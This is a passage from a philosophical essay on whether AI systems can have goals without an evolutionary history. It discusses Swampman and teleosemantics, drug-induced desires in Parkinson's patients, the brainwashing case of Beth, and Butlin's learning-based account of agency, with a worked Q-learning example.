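She also argues against philosophers who believe that Swampman's dispositions could determine what his thoughts are about. On their view, a thought of his might be about Davidson's wife because he tends to have it when he meets her. Millikan asks which meetings count. His actual meetings are a poor guide, since he might mistake her sister for her in the garden and never find out. If possible meetings count as well, these philosophers have to say which ones, including whether the wife may wear a disguise and whether Swampman may use glasses or a telescope. Millikan sees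 no principled way to decide without considering the conditions in which a person learned to use a concept, and Swampman never learned any concepts.

The same problem affects what the collector's double is looking for. A perfect forgery would please the double as much as a genuine stamp if nobody exposed it. The collector has spent years rejecting forgeries, which helps to settle that she wants a genuine stamp, but the double has no such history. The argument is most persuasive for desires about particular people and things. It is less clear that we need a history to say that someone wading out of cold water wants to get out.

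### Why an imaginary case may not refute the theory

Other philosophers accept the verdict but deny that it counts against the theory. Millikan holds that "belief" and "desire" name real kinds. The members of a real kind are alike for a good reason, so studying a few of them tells us about the rest. Samples of sulphur are alike because of their inner structure. Frogs are alike largely because their genes are copied from earlier frogs and selection removes most harmful changes.

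Swampman and Davidson are alike because they have the same inner constitution. Davidson and other people are alike because they belong to the same species. But it does not follow that Swampman and other people form a kind. Millikan considers the inference that humans have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, so Swampman probably has one too. She accepts it, but only as a piece of logic. No process connects Swampman to the human species and makes him like its members, so she thinks human psychology is not about him.

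Karen Neander points out that biologists define species by descent, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*, and she thinks philosophers should not interfere with that definition. Millikan agrees with the definition but thinks deferring to biologists is not enough, because the dispute might then be only about words.

Papineau compares a history of selection to the chemical composition of water. If a liquid on another planet looked and tasted like water but had a different composition, chemists would say it was not water rather than give up the claim that water is H2O. Papineau thinks that Swampman likewise only seems to represent things. Peter Schulte objects that water's composition explains how water behaves, whereas selection does not explain how mental states work now, since Swampman's states work the same way without it. Papineau answers that selection explains why the same features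 occur together in so many different animals. Sophisticated eyes evolved separately in dozens of lineages, and the systems that use them have similar structures because selection favoured animals that could fit their behaviour to their circumstances.

Papineau's defence requires Swampman to be imaginary. If the world contained many such creatures, Papineau concedes, scientists could not have found that all representing systems share a history of selection. The defence is therefore hard to use against AI systems, which are real and numerous. If training counts as selection, they have a history of it. Otherwise, they may be real examples of representation without selection, and a critic has to examine how they work now and show that they lack the features that go with representation in animals, such as recognising the same object from different angles.

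### Theories that do without history

Some philosophers agree that mental content depends on functions but explain functions without appealing to the past. Timothy Schroeder, whose theory of desire the collector satisfied, thinks that functions come from regulation. A regulating system detects how far something is from a certain state and corrects the difference, as the body does with its temperature. For example, a brain state represents prey if some system regulates it so that it corresponds to the presence of prey. Bence Nanay instead says that a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, which is roughly its success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. He applies this to the states that directly guide action, such as a representation of where a cup is and how heavy it is. Swampman seems to meet both conditions as soon as he exists.

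Hundertmark argues that Schroeder's and Nanay's theories face a dilemma because they rely on dispositions. On his definition, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if an object with the same relevant properties would do M in C under standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because standard conditions do not include cling film. A knight in armour is not vulnerable, because the armour is one of the relevant properties. Schroeder and Nanay have to decide whether a person's body and surroundings count among the relevant properties, like the armour, or are excluded from standard conditions, like the cling film.

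Suppose they are like the armour, so that the person's actual body and surroundings count. Someone in a pitch-dark room can still picture or hallucinate a stamp. On Schroeder's theory, her brain state represents a stamp only if her visual system would change that state when it failed to match the world. In the dark it would not, so the state would lose its content when the lights went out. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with an animal that is badly injured or has no possible mates. Nothing the animal does can improve its fitness, so on this theory it has none of the representations that distinguish actions from mere movements, even though injured animals plainly act.

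Schroeder and Nanay can avoid this by treating darkness and injury like cling film. They can say that the visual system would correct its states under standard conditions, with healthy eyes and enough light. But they then need to explain what makes those conditions standard. Hundertmark answers that standard conditions are those in which everything works as designed, and that design in biology is a matter of past selection. On this answer, the theory again depends on history, so Swampman, who has none, has no representations.

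The same dilemma applies to Mark Bauer's theory, which builds on Cummins's causal-role functions. Hundertmark thinks the dilemma would affect any theory of content that relies on dispositions whose exercise depends on the body and surroundings. He grants that someone might define standard conditions without history, or might base functions on what traits of a type generally do. The second part of the dilemma is weaker than the first, because history clearly does not determine the standard conditions for dissolving sugar. An opponent could say that the standard conditions for seeing are those that seeing requires, but she would then have to answer Millikan's questions about glasses and telescopes.

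### Swampman in the laboratory

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, agrees with Millikan that Swampman is not a counterexample, since nobody has shown that he is a representing system. But Richmond thinks Swampman can still illustrate how scientists explain behaviour. Researchers who study how frogs and toads catch prey show them cardboard cutouts. The animals respond to anything of roughly the right size that moves in the right way, so their hunting cannot depend on an insect's other features. It would be silly to object that cardboard is not prey. Richmond proposes to treat a history of selection like those other features, by removing it and checking whether psychological explanations still work.

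In the thought experiment, one neuroscience laboratory receives Davidson and another receives Swampman, and neither knows which it has. If explanations that mention representations depended on a history of selection, the laboratory with Swampman would have to do worse at something, but Richmond finds nothing it would do worse. Its models would predict behaviour just as well, reveal as much about the brain and be as useful to doctors. He concludes that the definition of representation, as cognitive scientists use the term, should not include a history of selection.

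Experiments that remove something can mislead if something else takes over its role, as one brain area sometimes does after another is damaged. Richmond thinks this is unlikely here, because the laboratories use the same methods and do not know whom they are studying. A defender of teleosemantics could say that Swampman's first few hours of learning are enough of a history. Richmond suggests sending Swampman to the laboratory sooner, and asks why the theory needs millions of years of evolution if a few hours of learning are enough.

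A historical theorist's best response is probably that psychologists explain success and error, and that without selection Swampman has nothing to succeed at. Richmond replies that psychologists can describe the behaviour more neutrally, for example by saying that someone given certain cues reaches a place more often than chance would predict. This seems right for much of psychology, but it does not show that the neutral description captures everything people mean by a mistake, which is what Millikan brought in history to explain. Richmond claims only that the explanatory role of representations gives no reason to define them historically, not that Swampman has them.

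### A network produced by chance

Swampman has a simple counterpart among machines. Suppose engineers train a neural network to play chess by rewarding it for winning, then save its weights in a file. A faulty device writes random bits to a disk and by chance produces an identical file. A third file is an ordinary copy of the trained one. All three make the same moves when the same program runs them on the same positions with any random choices fixed.

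If the network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this coincidence is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. It is still clearly possible, because any string of bits can occur in a file. Millikan half-jokingly doubts that Swampman is possible, because large organic molecules form only through long chains of reactions in the right order. Running a body's decay in reverse might produce him, but he would then be living backwards.

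The table applies the main positions to Swampman and the three files. The entries for the files extend the theories, most of which were written about organisms.

| Position | Swampman | Trained file | Ordinary copy | Chance file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | No desires | Goals possible if training confers functions | Same as the trained file | No goals |
| Butlin | Not an agent at first | An agent if the training was of the right kind | Depends on whether a copy inherits a learning history | Not an agent at first |
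| Schroeder on functions | Desires possible | Goals possible if it regulates its own states | Same | Same |
| Nanay | Desires possible | No goals, because it has no biological fitness | Same | Same |
| Richmond | Lack of history settles nothing | Open | Open | Open |

Developers usually train a model once and then run ordinary copies of it on many machines. Millikan treats copying as the main process that holds a species together, so a copied file could plausibly inherit whatever functions the original had. Copying may even strengthen the case for functions, because developers copy the networks that work well and discard others. The chess network, for example, has copies partly because it wins. This helps answer the objection that gradient descent isn't selection because nothing in it reproduces.

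Butlin's theory is harder to apply to copies, because Butlin specifies that claims about artificial agents concern particular implementations, not the algorithms they carry out. A new copy is arguably a new implementation, and it has not yet learned anything itself. If it could not inherit the original's history, engineers could deprive a network of its goals by moving it to another computer. That would be odd, so a theorist who thinks training can produce goals has good reason to let copies inherit them.

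Swampman also differs from the chance file because he learns. His brain begins to change as soon as he looks around, while the file's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it. A theorist who counts learning as selection could therefore grant that Swampman has desires within a week but deny that the chance file has goals. The same theorist would also deny desires to a human duplicate who could not learn, so this is not a double standard.

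Ordinarily, learning that a file came from a random device would be an excellent reason to expect it to do nothing useful. But once we know that the chance file is identical to the trained file, we know that they work the same way, whatever their origins. Someone who still says that only the trained file has goals must be using history constitutively, as part of what a goal is. We could easily repeat Richmond's experiment here by giving each file to a different team of researchers. Both teams would study the same numbers, and any explanation of the trained network's moves would also fit the other network's.

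### What a verdict on Swampman commits a critic to

A critic who denies that Swampman wants anything can consistently deny goals to a model file that arose by chance, for the same reason. But real AI systems are trained files or copies of them, so the critic still has to show that training is the wrong kind of history for having goals.

A critic who thinks Swampman has desires has accepted that a being can have them without any history. That critic cannot then deny that a machine has goals merely because it has no history, or has the wrong one. The critic may have other grounds for distinguishing the two. Swampman has a living body and perhaps feelings, and he could have children, which is why Nanay's theory can treat him differently from a chess network. But these are facts about what he is like now, and a critic who relies on them has given up the etiological condition.

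The critic could also retreat to treating history only as evidence, so that a missing history is a reason to doubt that something has goals but not proof that it has none. This doubt would be weaker for Swampman than for a neural network, because he is physically identical to a person whose desires nobody doubts, and the network is not. Many critics of machine goals have never said what they think of Swampman, and the charge of inconsistency applies only to those who would grant him desires.

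### What people say about duplicates

Philosophers often assume that most people would say Swampman has a mind. The closest evidence comes from experiments that ask people about duplicates a machine makes from an original. Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, report a study of 886 people from more than 100 countries, recruited through advertisements for a free personality test. Some participants imagined that scientists had scanned them and built a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. The rest imagined an android with a perfect computer simulation of their brain. Both groups then rated 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly).

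One statement participants rated was that the duplicate would have goals and ambitions. The average rating was 4.75 for the physical duplicate and about 4.5 for the android, according to Sytsma and Snater's supplemental materials. Both were significantly above the midpoint of 4, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But average agreement was weak, since 5 meant only "agree a little", and the answers varied widely. Participants agreed more strongly that the duplicates would see colours, which scored about 5.6 in both groups.

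Other studies suggest that people think duplication preserves bodies better than minds. Across the eight studies in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, participants reliably thought a physically duplicated being would keep more of its physical properties than its mental ones. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom found something similar in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*. They showed 5- and 6-year-olds a machine that seemed to duplicate a live hamster, and the children thought the second hamster shared more of the first one's physical properties than its memories.

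Each of these duplicates was copied from an original, so none is a Swampman. They are more like the ordinary copy of the chess network than the chance file. Participants who doubted that a duplicate had a mind may have been thinking of a soul that no machine could copy, rather than a missing history. No published experiment appears to have asked whether people would attribute desires to a duplicate that arose by chance. Researchers could test this by telling one group that scientists had built a duplicate from a scan and another that lightning had made the same duplicate by accident, then comparing how strongly each group agreed that it wanted things.

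## People whose desires were caused by a drug, an addiction or indoctrination

Neurologists regularly treat people whose desires have an abnormal origin. Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses to control movement and to learn from rewards. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the brain in place of dopamine. These drugs help patients move, but give some a powerful desire to gamble.

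CTV News reported the story of one such patient, Mary Martin. The agonist pramipexole, sold as Mirapex, got her out of a wheelchair and let her walk and take care of herself again. It also made her want to shop and eat more, and gamble obsessively. She and her husband knew of the gambling risk before she started, and she kept taking the drug because she was afraid of going back to the way she was before.

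Martin's case is a harder test of parity between humans and AI than the stamp collector's, because pramipexole had altered the brain that produced her desire to gamble, whereas the collector's new desire came from a brain that was working normally. Gambling caused by pramipexole also never helped any of Martin's ancestors have more children.

### How many patients the drugs affect

At a 2008 conference, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues presented DOMINION, a study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients aged 30 to 75 at 46 sites in the United States and Canada. The sites recruited patients during routine care, following plans meant to minimise selection bias. The researchers assessed each patient for four disorders over the previous six months. About two thirds of the patients were taking a dopamine agonist. The table gives the rates from the study's abstract and from MDedge, a medical news site.

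| Disorder | Patients on a dopamine agonist | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| At least one disorder | 17.1% | 6.9% |

Counting milder cases, 6.4% of the patients on agonists had a gambling problem. These figures may understate the long-term risk. A French team followed 411 patients for an average of 3.3 years, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that 52% of the 260 who took an agonist and had no such disorder at the start later developed one.

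A survey at one point in time cannot show that the drugs cause the gambling, because patients who take them may differ from other patients. Following patients who reduce or stop the drugs gives better evidence. The German clinical guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (Witt, Levin and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which impulse control disorders disappeared in 80% of patients who reduced the dose and in all of those who stopped. But in another study, 30% of patients still had a disorder two years after stopping.

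The drug probably does not act alone. In DOMINION, 7.1% of the patients with a disorder reported a family history of gambling problems, compared with 3.6% of the others. Anthony Lang, one of the researchers, told CTV News that the drug needs "fertile ground". Witt and colleagues say that scientists do not fully understand the mechanism. The drug may disturb the brain's signal for the difference between expected and actual reward, and also weaken the ability to hold back.

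### Whether the patients really want to gamble

Clinicians who describe these patients assume that the desire is real. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the US label for pramipexole, warns of "intense urges to gamble" and an inability to control them. Because patients may not recognise their behaviour as abnormal, the label advises doctors to ask about new urges and to consider lowering the dose. This advice would make no sense if the patients only seemed to want to gamble.

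Many of them do not feel that their new desires are alien. Lang said patients sometimes seem to enjoy the behaviour at first. Joseph Friedman, a neurologist who had seen about ten such gamblers, told Psychiatric Times that they do not find their gambling strange, even if they had never gambled before. He said they do not connect it with the drug or see it as a problem, so a doctor has to ask about it. Friedman could not explain how a drug produces such specific behaviour, but he had no doubt that it does.

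A philosopher could deny that some of these urges are desires. If people desire only what seems good to them, a patient who sees nothing good in gambling but cannot stop may have only a compulsion. But this conclusion depends on how gambling seems to him now, so it would be the same if he had never taken the drug, and it would not apply to a patient who enjoys gambling.

People treat addiction in the same way. Nicotine's effect on the brain causes much of a smoker's craving, yet anyone who helps a smoker quit assumes that the smoker wants cigarettes. Indoctrination is more complicated because it often comes with threats. In 1974 a small revolutionary group kidnapped the heiress Patricia Hearst, and about ten weeks later she took part in one of its bank robberies. Her lawyers argued that she had feared for her life and that her captors had indoctrinated her. She may not have shared the group's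 aims if she acted only out of fear, but if the indoctrination worked, she did share them, and the question is how much to blame her.

### Whether the desire is their own

Disputes about such people mostly concern whether a desire is really theirs, whether they can resist it, and whether they are responsible for acting on it. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* discusses a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became hypersexual after surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain. He insisted that his partner satisfy him. When he returned to normal, he had to face the fact that he could not control urges he did not want. The paper treats the urges as inauthentic because they conflicted with his values and beliefs. But it also calls them motivating, which implies that he really had them.

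*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* relates gambling in patients with similar brain implants to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict, who wants to take a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. He lacks freedom because he acts on it anyway.

Responsibility raises the same issue. According to *Addiction and autonomy*, people tend to blame someone who causes harm if they attribute it to the person's own will, and to sympathise if they attribute it to something else, such as Alzheimer's disease. *Gambling and Impulsivity Traits* applies this to gamblers who commit crimes, and mentions that Spanish courts in practice take account of reduced free will. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, which concerns outsiders taking control of brain implants, treats control as central to both autonomy and responsibility. A court that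 shows leniency to a compulsive gambler because his desire to gamble was so hard to control presupposes that he had the desire.

Frankfurt's approach explains what is wrong when a desire conflicts with the rest of a person's mind, but it is less helpful with Friedman's patients. If a man wants to gamble and is content to want it, nothing in his present state of mind conflicts with the desire, so anyone who still thinks the desire is not really his has to appeal to where it came from.

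### A philosopher with someone else's values

Alfred Mele argued for a historical condition of this kind in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), using a story about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard, and she came to value her work through years of her own choices. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things and publishes less. Their dean wants more from Beth, so without her knowledge he has psychologists find out what drives Ann, then hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to work. When she reflects on her new values, she approves of them as wholeheartedly as Ann approves of her own.

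Ann and Beth now have the same values and the same attitudes towards them, but Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous in living by those values. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on the past, because the two women do not differ in any relevant way in the present. Roughly, Mele holds that a person is not autonomous with respect to a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her control over her mental life, did not arrange this herself, and cannot now get rid of it.

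David Zimmerman's *That Was Then, This Is Now* (2003) treats the question as one of personal history versus psychological structure. In *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016), Michael McKenna asks whether two people exactly alike just before they act could differ in responsibility only because of their pasts. He had earlier defended the view that they could not, without committing himself to it, but here he argues for a limited historical condition on responsibility.

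Frankfurt thinks responsibility depends only on how a person relates to their values now. On his view, if Beth fully identifies with her values, she is responsible for acting on them, even though a manipulator gave them to her. His supporters can point out that nobody chooses the genes, parents and accidents that first shape their character, so it is hard to see why a brainwasher's influence should matter when these do not. They can also say that the story is disturbing because the dean has wronged Beth, whether or not she is responsible for what she does next.

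Mele can answer that an ordinary upbringing works through a child's growing ability to question what she learns, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to do so. This difference is real for a teenager but less clear for a small child, who has little control over her mental life for anyone to bypass.

Both sides assume that Beth now values philosophy, since they would have nothing to argue about if the brainwashing had failed. Mele's condition also rules out only a certain kind of bad history, so Swampman, who has no history, does not violate it. An etiological condition on goals, which a critic might use to deny that machines have them, requires a good history. So even someone who agrees with Mele about Beth needs a separate argument to show that a machine has no goals.

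### From "not its own goal" to "no goal"

Some critics who deny that machines have goals seem to skip that argument. They observe that engineers put a goal into a system, infer that the goal is not the system's own, and conclude that the system has no goal. Cappelen and Dever answer two objections that help to separate these steps. The first is that language models do not really have goals because they have "just been trained to act in certain ways". The second is that the models were trained into their goals instead of selecting them, so success is good for the trainer and not for the model. The second objection is about whose goals they are, which presupposes that the goals exist.

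Replacing the machine in a critic's argument with a patient can show what kind of argument it is. "Martin does not want to gamble, because a drug gave her the desire" is plainly a bad argument, but "Martin's desire to gamble is not really her own, because a drug gave it to her" is at least worth discussing. An argument about a machine that is plausible only in the second form is about whether the machine's desires are its own, not whether it has them. Heylighen's point that AI systems have "acquired preferences" that serve their users looks like an argument of this kind. Acquired preferences can affect behaviour as much as innate ones, and a desire to gamble can empty a bank account whether or not it is authentic, so his reassurance has to come from what the preferences are for.

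A goal can belong both to whoever instilled it and to whoever now has it. Beth's dean wanted her to write more, and after the brainwashing she wants that too. The same reply applies if the critic objects that a model's goal is really the company's because an AI company, unlike a drug, has purposes.

Other critics have not confused whether a goal is a system's own with whether the system has a goal. Fred Dretske held that a system is an agent only if it has learned to link what it detects with what it does. Butlin suggests that one might partly justify this by saying that agents need some independence from their designers' knowledge. This sounds like a condition on ownership, but it also bears on whether the system has a goal at all. A thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room because its designer wired it to, and we can explain this without supposing that it wants anything. Dretske wrote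 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed artificial networks that learn. Millikan and Papineau base their historical conditions on a theory of what mental states are about, not on a view about ownership.

### Goals that parents instil in their children

Cappelen and Dever answer the objection about trained-in goals by comparing models with children. Parents instil many of their children's interests, but these can still be the children's own goals and affect how well their lives go. Suppose a father who loves chess starts teaching his daughter when she is four and praises her whenever she wins. At twenty she plays in tournaments. A friend might ask whether she is playing for herself or for her father, but nobody would deny that she wants to win.

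Cappelen and Dever grant that such goals can be authentic to different degrees. They resist a stricter standard that requires a model to have its own separate interest in choosing a goal. People chose few of their interests because of some further interest, so most human goals would fail this standard too.

The comparison with humans is a good answer to the claim that an instilled goal cannot be a real one, but it does not show that training can create goals where there were none. A child wants food, warmth and company before her parents teach her anything, and they instil new goals partly by appealing to desires she already has, such as a desire for praise. A network with random weights presumably has no goals for its trainers to appeal to. Training would have to produce both the goals and the system that forms them, whereas humans get these from evolution and early development as well as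 from their parents.

### Why the patients still pass a historical test

A teleosemanticist can accept that Martin wants to gamble and still hold a historical condition on desires, because she meets the condition if it applies to the mechanism that forms desires. Pramipexole disrupts that mechanism, but the mechanism keeps its function, as a heart does in cardiac arrest, and what it produces can be defective and still be a desire. Martin's desire also does what desires are supposed to do, since it combines with her beliefs about where she can gamble and moves her to go there.

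This theory may even explain the patients better than its rivals do. Doctors say that these gamblers have a disorder, even those who enjoy gambling and find nothing odd about it. If a man's desires, feelings and values all agree, it is hard to tell from his present state of mind alone what has gone wrong. A teleosemanticist can say that his desire-forming system is not doing what selection favoured it for. A rival could instead appeal to harm, which is part of the definition Witt and colleagues use for these disorders. But people also harm themselves through foolish choices, so harm alone does not make something a disorder.

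The teleosemanticist's reply works best if the drug amplifies an existing process, as Lang's remark about fertile ground suggests. Beth's case is harder because the brainwashers installed her new values, so her brain's own system for forming values may have had no part in producing them. A theory that considered only how a state arose might imply that she does not value philosophy at all. A better answer is that she does value it, because the systems in her brain that use values to plan and act have the right evolutionary history and use the new values just as they used the old ones. Millikan can give this answer because the systems that use a representation are central to her theory of content.

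These replies defend the mechanism-level condition but not the goal-level one. Evolution did not select Martin's desire to gamble or Beth's devotion to philosophy. The critic could say that Martin's desire has a history of learning, because the drug may have reinforced her gambling once she began. But if reinforcement counts even when a drug has distorted the brain's reward signals, the critic cannot dismiss a model's training merely because its rewards were artificial. The critic can still hold that Martin and Beth have evolved systems for forming and using desires, and that nothing in a neural network has a comparable function. Both women meet this mechanism-level condition without needing an exception, and whether a network can meet it depends on what its training did.

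## Two networks that behave alike but were trained differently

Suppose two neural networks play the same video game and always make the same moves. One, the player, learned by trying moves and receiving points. Engineers trained the other, the mimic, to copy the player. Butlin holds that only the player is an agent with a goal, because the two networks learned those moves in different ways. His account sets one of the most explicit etiological conditions on machine goals, and, unusually, some existing machines meet it. To test whether it treats AI more strictly than humans, we need to apply it to a person who learned as the mimic did.

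### Dretske's bird and the red pellets

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which an action is behaviour that thought governs. Dretske wanted to explain how the content of a thought, and not only its physical form, could affect what an animal does. As Butlin sets the theory out, a system's output of some type B can be an action only if:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
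2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

A particular output is then an action when an R-state causes it through the connection that learning set up.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, the pellets taste good, and it learns to peck when it is in that state. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response would rarely have brought food, and the bird would not have learned to do it. The correlation between the state and the pellets therefore helps to explain why the bird now pecks. For Dretske, this means the state has come to represent red pellets, and being in it amounts to thinking there are some in front of the bird.

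### Why the connection has to be learned

Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why learning, rather than evolution or design, has to set up the connection. Suppose a chick pecks at grain from the day it hatches, because chicks that did so survived. One of its visual states correlates with grain, and the correlation helps to explain why its ancestors passed the connection on. This explanation resembles the one for the bird, with selection in place of learning, yet Dretske has to deny that the chick is acting. He would also have to deny that a newborn baby is acting when it searches for milk by instinct.

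Dretske's requirement is nearly the opposite of Heylighen's. Heylighen thinks AI systems lack a drive to dominate because natural selection did not shape them, whereas Dretske thinks behaviour wired in by natural selection is not yet action. A network that started from random weights and learned everything it does lacks the history Heylighen requires but is a good candidate for the one Dretske requires, so a critic cannot simply cite both views as evidence that machines have the wrong history.

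One answer to Dennett is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this answer simple but unsatisfying. It shows that the requirement classifies these cases as most people want, but does not explain why learning matters. He thinks independence from designers is only part of the explanation, so his own account relies on a requirement that he does not claim to have fully justified.

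The learning requirement is also why Dretske, in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), denies that anything artificial can be genuinely intelligent. One way to reconcile this with networks that learn is to say that engineers make the network but not what it learns. On that reading, any intelligence the network gains by learning is genuine but not artificial, and Dretske's conclusion does not rule out machine goals.

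Paul McNamara (1993) questioned the learning requirement in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*. He distinguished a system acquiring a representational state from a state coming to represent something. Engineers could build a state into a machine that begins to represent something only later, in a way they had predicted. Similarly, the bird's visual system could already respond to red pellets before it had eaten any, and learning only gave that response a use.

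### An image classifier that would count as an agent

Butlin thinks Dretske's theory is too lenient. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns each picture a probability for every category, and gradient descent then adjusts its weights to make the correct label more probable. After enough pictures, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pandas. AlexNet has learned to output "panda" when the pattern occurs, and it learned this partly because of the correlation. It meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks it pursues no goal and merely performs a function, as a heart does.

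AlexNet's answers make no difference to what it sees next, and the feedback in training concerns only the picture it has just labelled. Animals and game players are in a different position, because their behaviour changes the situation they face and a good move may pay off only much later. Butlin therefore proposes the "instrumental view", on which something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

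1. A process that includes learning leads it to select some of its outputs according to its inputs.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the function of the process is to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions.

On this view, agency requires learning and instrumental behaviour together. A robot programmed to take the shortest route through a certain maze behaves instrumentally but has learned nothing. A program that finds out which of several slot machines pays best learns from reward, but it is not an agent either, because pulling one lever does not change the situation it faces next.

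### How a reward reaches an earlier move

Butlin's main example of an agent is DQN, a system that in 2015 matched human players on Atari video games. It receives the pixels on the screen and the score. From these it learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, a method called Q-learning calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

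Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system multiplies the error by a learning rate and adds the result to its old estimate.

In a small game, the player starts in a room with a coin and a key. Taking the coin gives 2 points and ends the game. Taking the key gives no points but leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest gives 10 points and ends the game. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all the estimates start at 0.

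In the first game, the player happens to take the key. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the key's value stays at 0. The player then opens the chest. Nothing follows, so the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the chest's value rises by half of that, to 5.

In the second game, the key again earns no points, but it now leads to a move with a value of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the key's value rises to 2.25.

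| Stage | Value of taking the key | Value of opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | 0 | 0 |
| After game 1 | 0 | 5 |
| After game 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After game 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After many games | Close to 9 | Close to 10 |

The coin's value can never rise above 2, so after two games the player rates the key above the coin, although taking the key has never earned a point. In a longer game, credit would keep passing back one move at a time. Butlin concludes that we can explain such a player's moves by what they contribute to later reward, and that this kind of explanation attributes a goal to the whole system.

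Butlin thinks the player can be an agent without representing where its moves lead. He counts it as enough for the player to use Monte Carlo control, in which it plays many complete games, averages the total points that followed each move, and then prefers the moves with higher averages. He also accepts R-Max, which records where each action leads and plans several steps ahead.

### The mimic

Now suppose engineers record the finished player's choices, which are to take the key in one room and open the chest in the other. They train the mimic on these recordings by supervised learning, as with AlexNet. Each adjustment depends only on whether the mimic's choice matched the recorded one, not on points. If the recordings had come from a player that always walked into a wall, the same training would have taught the mimic to do that.

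Some people argue that reinforcement learning cannot be necessary for agency, because supervised learning could reproduce the behaviour of any system trained on reward. Butlin accepts that it could, but denies that the copy would be an agent. He admits that the copy's actions are instrumental in a sense, because their value explains why the original system performed them. But this value affected only how the copy's training data was produced, whereas the original system's learning algorithm was sensitive to it.

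Butlin's view of functions gives him a good argument for distinguishing the two networks. He holds that when training preserves a feature of a network because of some effect, the feature's function is to have that effect. Training preserved the mimic's weights because their output matched the recordings. If the mimic copies a losing move that the player makes in some rare situation, it has done what it is supposed to do, and if it departs from the recordings and wins, it has made a mistake. Since the player's failure is losing, the two networks can be subject to different standards even while they make the same moves. The argument works only if training confers functions. If it doesn't, neither network is supposed to do anything, and even the player has no goal in Butlin's sense.

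The learning rule also creates a problem for Butlin. Suppose the mimic has learned to copy the player's values as well as its choices, so it gives 9 to the key, 10 to the chest and 2 to the coin. The engineers then let it play with Q-learning switched on. When it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. When it opens the chest, the error is 10 − 10 = 0. No weight changes, however long it plays. Butlin has to say either that the mimic is still not an agent or that it has become one without any change in how it works. The second answer fits his account better, since a different score would have changed the weights, so the reward now helps preserve them. This answer is no stranger than his verdict that Swampman would not be an agent at first, but anyone who rejects that verdict will probably reject this one too.

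Butlin considers basing agency on what happens just before an output, such as reasoning. He objects that this approach would have trouble telling DQN from AlexNet, since neither reasons much about a given output. But DQN works partly by estimating future reward, and AlexNet does nothing similar. This difference could separate the two in a theory based only on how networks work now, though such a theory would group the mimic that copies values with DQN. History is therefore needed to separate DQN from the mimic, but not from AlexNet. A teleosemanticist could reply that the numbers in DQN are about future reward only because of how it learned them, so even the contrast with AlexNet would depend on history.

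### An apprentice who learned only by copying

Suppose an apprentice baker's master shows her every movement and immediately corrects her mistakes. She learns to cut the top of each loaf before baking, which lets the bread expand without tearing. Nobody tells her why, and she goes home before the loaves come out of the oven. Like the mimic's feedback, hers specifies the correct output for each situation and contains nothing about later effects. After two years the master retires, and she runs the bakery alone. When she cuts a loaf, anyone would say that she is trying to make good bread.

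The woman is clearly an agent on the instrumental view, which requires only that some of her outputs come from the right process. As a child, she learned to open doors and ask for help because of the results these actions brought. The mimic has never learned anything this way, so it is not an agent on this view. Both are judged by the same standard, which means there is no double standard at the level of the whole system.

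The baker's particular actions are harder to explain on this view. Butlin holds that an output is an action only if the system produces it because of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. If each movement has to meet this condition separately, her cut seems to fail for the same reason as the mimic's moves.

Butlin could answer that the baker's copying was instrumental, since she copied her master to earn praise and a wage, while the mimic never copied to get anything. This would make her cut an action, but it would attribute the wrong goal to her, because she no longer has a master to please and would say that she wants the bread to be good.

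A better answer is that Butlin allows reasoning, as well as learning, to make a process sensitive to instrumental value. The baker may not know what the cut is for, but she knows that the routine it belongs to produces bread, and she carries out the routine for that reason. She therefore still counts as having the goal, without an exception for humans, but the same answer must be available for machines. If a larger system contained the mimic and ran it because it had worked out that doing so would win games, the mimic's moves would serve that system's goal, even though the mimic had learned them by copying.

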